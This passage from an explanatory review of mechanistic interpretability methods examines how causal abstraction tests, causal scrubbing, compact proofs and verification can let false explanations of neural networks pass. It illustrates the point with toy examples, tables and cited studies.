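One hypothesis that did not pass was that the equality network keeps a copy of the first item and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50%, roughly chance, with every kind of map. The flexible map could fit 1,000 training examples with an IIA of over 99%, but its IIA never exceeded 55% when it was trained on 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small to represent the very complex function that the proof requires. In practice, a flexible map can make some false hypotheses pass, but not necessarily all of them.

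### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation can pass even without a learned map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, which made 45,543 explanations in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms achieved perfect IIA, with a combined total of 159 different alignments.

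As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These totals partly reflect Méloux and colleagues' choice to count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. A network with spare neurons may contain two copies. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so the behaviour rules out very few explanations. The finding that two different algorithms both achieved perfect IIA in the same network is harder to dismiss.

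They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were tiny, so this is only weak evidence about language models.

Méloux and colleagues note that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Two alignments that both allow control are equally useful for that purpose. But a researcher who wants to know which algorithm the network runs cannot learn this from a test that two different algorithms pass.

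### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest remedy is to go back to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested how well this works on networks whose algorithm they had chosen. The task is to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each record whether one of three pairs of items matches. This formula is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". They trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first formula in its second layer, and another to store those of the second formula in the same layer. They then tested each formula as a hypothesis about each network.

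| Values the network was trained to store | Hypothesis tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | The same | About 100% | About 100% |
| "A and B", "B and C" | "B", "A or C" | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
| "B", "A or C" | The same | About 100% | 100% |
| "B", "A or C" | "A and B", "B and C" | About 65% | 100% |

With linear maps, the test identified the right algorithm both times, but with the flexible map, both algorithms passed. However, the researchers had trained the networks to store each value in its own group of neurons, so a linear map was bound to fit. The result shows that restricting the map to linear ones works when the encoding is linear, but not that networks usually encode their variables this way.

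The definition of causal abstraction gives no reason to prefer linear maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an abstraction of a model carries over to any invertible recoding of the model. The reason for restricting alignments to linear maps must therefore come from facts about networks or from the purpose of the explanation.

One reason to restrict the alignment to linear maps is that later layers begin by multiplying activations by a matrix, so they can easily use a linearly encoded value. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this a decent heuristic. Another reason is that a linear map cannot compute whether two items are equal, so if that result appears in a single coordinate of the map's output, the network probably computed it.

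This protection depends on the hypothesis, because a linear map can still do linear computations. Suppose a layer only stores three numbers, a, b and c, and later layers add them. The hypothesis is that this layer already contains the sum a + b. A rotation can align one axis with a + b. With a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 5, 6), the intervention along that axis changes a + b from 3 to 9 and keeps a − b at −1. The layer then holds (4, 5, 3) and the network outputs 12, as predicted, so the hypothesis passes even though the layer has added nothing.

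*Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which linear maps can go wrong by connecting causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable in the hypothesis. It also finds such cases experimentally. In one case, a more expressive map that combined a rotation with a further linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper adds that finding such an imitation doesn't show that the real variable is absent, since the network might encode it non-linearly.

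Some networks use non-linear encodings. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by giving each position a different order of magnitude. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained language model with a non-linearly encoded causal variable. Sutter and colleagues point to models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, but Geiger, Harding and Icard classify the same research as evidence of linear features with several dimensions. DAS with linear maps can't show whether an encoding is linear, because it assumes that it is.

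*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes the restriction in its definition of a representation. The maps between activations and the simpler model must be linear in both directions, and neither may make a vector longer. This gives compact representations that make circuits easier to compare, which is a good practical reason for the restriction but does not show whether the network itself uses those representations.

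### Requiring success on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason to restrict maps that doesn't depend on how networks encode information. They compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem to the "triviality arguments" that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle used to challenge the idea that a system performs a computation whenever some mapping links its states to those of the computation. A common reply was that the mapping must also preserve cause and effect. The theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

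Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless accept that a network implements every algorithm for which such a map exists, because the map lets a researcher control the network perfectly through the algorithm's variables. But they hold that a claim of this kind can be true without being a good explanation. Researchers observe only a small sample of a network's behaviour, and they want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. An explanation should therefore help them predict cases that were not used to find the map.

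The IOI experiments support this requirement, provided that the new inputs are different enough. The 100% result on random networks came from new sentences, but these could contain names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the maps on entirely different names, they could no longer find a successful alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the flexible map still reached 100% and the linear map did fairly well. The map for the random model had apparently relied on particular names, while the trained model had learned something that applied to new ones.

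Testing the map on new inputs is not always a sufficient check. The random equality network scored over 80% on new inputs made of random numbers, and both formulas for A, B and C also passed on new examples. The test examples in these cases came from the same distribution as the training examples, so a map that had learned a general rule could apply it to both.

The researcher must therefore decide which kinds of new input matter. For a task that judges whether a price lies between two limits, Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest changing the currency, because the comparison should work the same way in Canadian dollars and Turkish lira. They also cite evidence that locating causal variables with linear maps helps predict a model's behaviour on such variants. Requiring an alignment to generalise to new inputs has a better independent justification than requiring it to be linear, since explanations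 are partly meant to predict new cases. But how strict this requirement is still depends on which inputs the researcher holds back.

### Penalising complexity

A third remedy is to count a complicated map against the hypothesis. If the map contains a table of answers, it is part of the explanation, so an enormous map makes the explanation complex even when the algorithm is simple.

Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a feature from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode. Researchers tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the information needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues report that none of these settled the debate, and they know of no principled way to trade an alignment map's complexity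 against its accuracy.

The reason for preferring simple maps is sound, but it doesn't determine how many more points of IIA would justify adding a layer to the map. Simplicity also doesn't always pick out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that it could not in their small networks, and they ask whether one additional node is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Reporting how complex the map has to be may be more informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, only the deeper maps worked well before training. As training progressed, maps with one or two layers also reached perfect accuracy, and in the fully trained model a linear map came close. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task. The change must come from the network, since the hypothesis and the kinds of map stayed the same. Sutter and colleagues say that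 this pattern makes a linear encoding seem plausible, but that they can't justify the intuition formally.

In their 2026 study of causal abstraction metrics, Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their metric doesn't rule out maps contrived to pass. They list three partial safeguards: giving each variable a separate group of parts, testing whether the parts left out of the explanation have no influence, and intervening on several variables at once. The first and third don't exclude Sutter and colleagues' construction, which already uses separate groups and passes when several variables change together. Testing the parts left out is more promising, because the construction hides information in its spare coordinates.

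### Using different hypotheses for different inputs

A researcher can also keep the map simple and reduce the number of inputs the hypothesis has to explain. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used DAS with linear maps to test which partial results each of the model's 12 layers contained.

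Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could locate each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the total. In between, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers did better than the hypotheses for the other two pairs, but none of the three was fully accurate. They conclude that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

The hypothesis that a layer contains the total had perfect IIA in every layer, even the early ones where the model had apparently not added anything yet. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial. Swapping 256 dimensions can transfer all the information about the three numbers, which is enough to determine the total.

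One solution is a combined model that chooses a hypothesis for each input. It may start by adding the first two numbers for one input and the last two for another. It can also assign an input to a model with no intermediate variables, which only links the input to the correct output. Because that model doesn't describe the network's internal steps, it can't be wrong about them.

Pîslar and colleagues measure the strength of a combined model by the number of inputs it assigns to hypotheses with internal structure, and its faithfulness by IIA. They report that strength trades off against faithfulness, because a researcher can raise IIA by moving difficult inputs to the empty model. On this task and another in Boolean logic, combined models explained more inputs than single hypotheses did at every level of faithfulness.

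Geiger and colleagues had selected inputs in a similar way in 2021, when they tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took 1,000 examples, linked two examples if swaps between them succeeded in both directions, and looked for the largest group in which every pair was linked. The hypothesis succeeds on all swaps within such a group by definition, so the evidence is the group's size. If half of all pairs were linked at random, the largest group would still have about 15 members.

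Both methods allow for a hypothesis that is true of a network only on some inputs, which the researcher finds partly by looking at where the hypothesis succeeds. This is reasonable if the network uses different procedures for different inputs. That claim would be more convincing if the researcher could predict which procedure the network will use from a feature of the input, such as whether an addition involves carrying. Without such a rule, the choice of inputs can let a false hypothesis pass, just as a flexible map can, though reporting the number of inputs covered at least shows how many the researcher has excluded.

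## How can a false hypothesis still pass, and what would catch it?

A false hypothesis can pass even when nobody has chosen the inputs or the alignment map to suit it. Earlier examples involved features that nearly always occur together, classes too small to permit any swaps, and hidden pathways. A false hypothesis can also pass because causal scrubbing breaks correlations that the hypothesis leaves out. Some of these correlations hurt the network's performance, and breaking them raises the score, so an incomplete hypothesis does not always look worse than a complete one.

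### When an omission raises the score

Redwood Research describes two ways a false hypothesis can pass. In one, the network uses a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, and the hypothesis leaves out the parts of the network that inhibit it. The IOI circuit, for example, includes heads that lower the right name's score. On inputs where the rule works, the inhibitory parts only hurt performance, so scrubbing them improves it.

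As an invented example, suppose the rule adds 4 to the logit difference, a second helpful mechanism adds 1, and an inhibitory part subtracts 1. The full network scores 4. A hypothesis that includes only the rule also scores 4 if the resampled parts contribute nothing on average. It appears complete, although it omits two mechanisms that affect every answer.

The other way a false hypothesis can pass is through noise. Suppose a network outputs the right answer plus two error terms, both equal to the same random number n, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The total error is 2n, so the average squared error is 4. If the hypothesis lets the algorithm draw the two terms from different inputs, they partly cancel, and the average squared error falls to 2. Features that share a neuron can cause errors of this kind. The improvement can offset the loss from omitting something useful elsewhere, so the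 overall score doesn't drop. Redwood Research cites the bracket checker's unexpected rise from 77% to 84% as a real case.

### The guessing game

The developers of causal scrubbing also constructed an extreme case. A network receives a number and a setting, which is "easy" or "hard" equally often. It must guess the last bit of the number's hash, the output of a procedure that scrambles numbers so thoroughly that the result looks random. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know", and earns these points:

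| Setting | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The network can't compute hashes, so any guess has a 50% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.5 points on average in the easy setting and loses 5 in the hard one. The network follows the best policy, which is to guess when the setting is easy and answer "I don't know" when it is hard. This policy earns an average of (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 points.

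Now take the false hypothesis that the network guesses on easy inputs and gives the *correct* answer on hard ones. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same answer under the hypothesis. If the network guesses 0 and 1 equally often, half the replacements are easy and half are hard.

| Original input | Replacement | Network's output | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
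| Easy | Easy | The same guess | 0.5 |
| Easy | Hard | "I don't know" | 0 |
| Hard | Easy | The correct answer | 10 |
| Hard | Hard | "I don't know" | 0 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the scrubbed average is 10.5 / 4 = 2.625 points, more than ten times the network's actual score. The third row causes this inflation. To replace a hard input, the algorithm computes the correct answer and picks an easy input on which the network's guess happens to match it, so the swap supplies information that the network lacks.

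A researcher would notice such a large gap between the two averages. But if a right answer in the hard setting earned 0.5 points instead of 10, the network would behave the same way, since guessing would still lose points. The scrubbed average would then be (0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.25, the same as the original, and the false hypothesis would pass.

### Averages or individual outputs?

Comparing the outputs on each input before and after scrubbing would expose the problem. In half of all runs, scrubbing changes a guess to "I don't know" or the reverse. This doesn't show up in the average because the gains on hard inputs cancel the losses on easy ones.

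*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a simpler case of cancellation. The task is to add several numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1. The graph under test adds them correctly and then adds 2 by mistake, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter.

| Last number | Replacement | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
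| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, while shuffled labels give an error of 6. Squared error would have shown the change, because its average would rise from 4 to 6. The post recommends checking the loss on individual samples, and warns that cancellation is more likely when a model does badly on the task, because swaps can then improve its answers more.

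The developers compared averages because part of a network's behaviour may be noise, and an explanation that had to reproduce every output would have to explain the noise too. Even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation. In the discussion below *Practical Pitfalls*, Shlegeris adds that a researcher may want to know why a model does well on one dataset to predict whether it will do well on another. Random interference between features doesn't help with that prediction, but an explanation that left it out would score worse on a measure that compares outputs run by run. Another commenter says that the choice to compare averages was controversial even among the authors.

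This is a good reason to tolerate some differences between individual outputs, but researchers should still examine them. The same runs provide both measurements, so reporting both takes almost no extra work. If the average stays the same while many outputs change, researchers can check whether the changes follow a pattern. They do in the addition example, where the error depends entirely on whether the last number went up or down.

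### Outputs alone, and one swap at a time

Even a run-by-run comparison can miss invented mechanisms that never affect the output, such as the evenness variable in the sum example. In the extreme case, the network and the hypothesis both answer "yes" to every input. The hypothesis can then include any intermediate steps, because no swap will make the two outputs differ. Causal scrubbing and IIA would both accept it. Besides checking intermediate values, a researcher might rule out such inventions in advance by preferring simpler hypotheses.

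Tests can also miss errors by changing only one variable at a time, as early work on causal abstraction did. Consider a network that reports whether a number is between 5 and 10. It contains five copies of the whole test and outputs the majority answer. The false hypothesis gives the copies different jobs:

- Copies 1 and 2 check whether the number is at least 5.
- Copies 3 and 4 check whether it is at most 10.
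- Copy 5 checks both.
- The output is "yes" if at least four of the five answers are "yes".

Swapping one copy never changes the network's output, because the other four still agree, and it never changes the hypothesis's output either. For a number in the range, the four remaining answers are all "yes", which is enough. For a number outside it, at least two of the remaining answers are "no", which is too many. Every swap of one copy therefore gives the predicted result, and the hypothesis has an IIA of 100%.

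Swapping two copies together exposes the error. When the base input is 1 and the source input is 7, the hypothesis predicts that swapping copies 1 and 2 will produce four "yes" answers, and so a final answer of "yes". In the network, only the two swapped copies output "yes", so the majority answer is still "no".

Causal scrubbing also catches this hypothesis, because it replaces all five copies in the same run. Suppose the dataset contains only 1, 7 and 18, equally often. The network answers "yes" only to 7, so its average output is 1/3, counting "yes" as 1. When the reference input is 7, copies 1 and 2 can each receive 7 or 18, because both numbers are at least 5. Copies 3 and 4 can each receive 1 or 7. Each of these four copies therefore answers "yes" half the time, while copy 5 always receives 7 and answers "yes". The majority is "yes" if at least two of the other four answer "yes", which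 happens with probability 11/16. When the reference input is 1 or 18, the majority is always "no". The scrubbed average is therefore 1/3 × 11/16 = 11/48, or about 23% instead of 33%.

### Letting a critic add detail

Redwood Research doubts that any test can efficiently reject every false explanation, and it treats interpretability arguments as claims that later arguments may overturn. It therefore proposes an adversarial check in which a critic, either a person or a program, adds detail to the hypothesis and looks for additions that change the score. If a small addition changes the score a lot in either direction, the original hypothesis left out something that matters.

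The check combines the critic's hypothesis with the original by allowing a swap only if both hypotheses allow it. In the guessing game, the critic can add that the setting (easy or hard) matters. The algorithm can then swap inputs only with others of the same difficulty, and the score drops from 2.625 to 0.25. In the altered game, this addition has no effect because the score was already 0.25, but the critic can lower it to 0 by adding that the correct answer matters instead.

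Shlegeris later pointed out that this amounts to choosing the set of permitted swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst, instead of the largest set. But a combined hypothesis still can't expose every cancellation. In the addition example, scrubbing keeps +1 and −1 equally common whatever classes the critic proposes, so swaps from +1 to −1 are always as frequent as swaps from −1 to +1, and the average error stays at 2.

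A reply below *Practical Pitfalls* suggests a harsher version that does expose this case, in which the critic replaces every member of a class with the worst one. Setting the last number to +1 in every run gives an error of 2 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 3. But, as another commenter notes, a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

The greater difficulty is that the critic may want to redraw the network's graph. If the two graphs have the same shape, or can be given the same shape by adding nodes that do nothing, each node of the combined hypothesis can hold a pair of values, one from each hypothesis. Some rewrites can't be combined this way. For example, the researcher might split an activation into an estimate and a residual, while the critic splits it into two directions. Swapping the residual changes both directions at once, so the critic's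 hypothesis neither permits nor forbids it.

The developers called this "a pretty bad problem", because rewriting the graph is often the only way to state a hypothesis. They had no solution, and neither did the Alignment Research Center, which had worked on much the same problem. Later work has made more progress on narrower guarantees, where the graph or the kind of intervention is fixed in advance.

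### Proving a bound on performance

The Alignment Research Center later funded a different approach, in which an explanation has to help prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. A bound close to the true accuracy and a short proof are both evidence for the explanation.

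They call the method "pessimal ablation". The proof sets the unexplained parts to the most damaging values they take on any input. If the network still answers correctly, it must also do so with the real values. Breaking a correlation can therefore only weaken the guarantee, whereas in causal scrubbing it can raise the score. For example, if a number between 0 and 10 is added to its negative, the sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each separately can guarantee only that the sum is at least −10.

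Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks. The models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. The explanation is that the head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and that the head copies what it attends to. The table gives average results for four of their 102 proof strategies.

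| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Separate the model's three paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, but without a step that preserves a shared dependence | 34.9% | 2 million |

The first proof needs no explanation but is extremely long because it checks every input. A trivial hypothesis, in which everything matters, leads back to the same check, so the length of its proof exposes it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses the bound to measure an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof to measure its simplicity.

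Shorter proofs gave looser bounds, partly because the explanation is only approximately true. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was generally tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely.

The main obstacle is that small errors can add up in the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound became useless, although the actual combined error was small. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A good explanation can therefore score poorly when it is judged by a compact proof, and this becomes more likely with each added layer.

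The approach has nevertheless distinguished better explanations from worse ones. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two competing explanations of such networks, and the attempt to build proofs from them exposed a gap in both, because neither yielded a useful bound on accuracy. A proof based on a new explanation that unified them guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and it ran three times faster than checking every input.

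*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to an MLP block in a network that does modular addition. Earlier work had checked what the block does by running it on every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues found that the block's neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. They used this to bound the block's error without trying every pair.

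For all of these proofs, people had to write a strategy by hand for each kind of model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to construct such a strategy automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of many layers with a single set of features. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds within an MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from interactions between features, because the proof treats each neuron as if one feature dominated it. In ordinary crosscoders, the largest feature accounted for only about 30% of a neuron's input on average.

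### Checking every replacement value

Gross and colleagues bound a network's accuracy. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead guarantee that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network for any replacement values the other parts receive from a specified range of inputs. They use a neural network verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a continuous region instead of testing individual points. In each case, the replacement values all come from a single input, so they are consistent with one another but not necessarily with the circuit's own input.

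Their tests on small image classifiers show how much checking only a few sampled replacements can miss. The table shows the share of circuits that met the guarantee, for each type of ablation used to find them, and the average time it took to find a circuit with the verifier.

| Dataset | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Verifier | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46% | 33% | 100% | 90 minutes |
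| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38% | 41% | 100% | 48 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58% | 56% | 100% | 12 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 57% | 63% | 100% | 3 minutes |

Ordinary ablation took less than a second and found circuits of similar size. The verified circuits are therefore more reliable mainly because they contain different parts, not many more parts. But the guarantee covers only the chosen inputs and replacement range, and doesn't establish what any part of the circuit represents.

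Verification methods have begun to work on transformers, with restrictions. For pretrained transformers, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends an observation about a mechanism on one input to every small change around that input. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verifies circuits for tasks such as closing quotation marks. At the scale of GPT-2, however, he first modifies the model, replaces the attention heads he keeps with short programs, and adjusts how later parts of the model read their results, so the guarantee applies to the modified model, not the original.

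### Certifying an average

A proof that covers every case usually takes too much computation for a large model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a method that takes less computation and gives a guarantee about the average result of an intervention test. The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how often each occurs. The method then gives a range that contains the true average with, say, 95% confidence.

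A standard formula gives the number of runs needed to know an average to within ±ε, for scores between 0 and 1:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where δ is the acceptable chance of error. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes 738 runs and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400. The formula is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when these look good, which makes the reported score too favourable.

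Asiaee's ranges remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The more efficient version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the bets against it have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the method discards any value whose bets reach that multiple. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, because the method reweights the results to match the declared frequencies.

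Asiaee applied this to simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version kept some of the 512 neurons in one layer, and the test swapped each kept neuron's activation with a fixed probability. At a swap probability of 10%, the best version agreed with the original network on 99% of runs, and 64 runs were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. At 50%, the same version agreed on only 69% of runs, and none of the simplified versions could be certified at 90%.

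For the IOI task, Asiaee restored a circuit's activations in runs on corrupted sentences and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. A 13-head circuit restored 97% on average, and 102 runs were enough to certify at least 90%. A circuit of only three heads needed 110 runs. Asiaee caps scores at 100%, so overshooting on one sentence can't compensate for falling short on another. But the cap also hides overshooting, which could be a sign that the circuit omits an inhibitory part.

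Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. More runs reduce the uncertainty about a score without making the score a better test of the hypothesis. In the addition example, the method would certify more and more precisely that the scrubbed graph has an average error of 2, the same as the original, even though the hypothesis is false.
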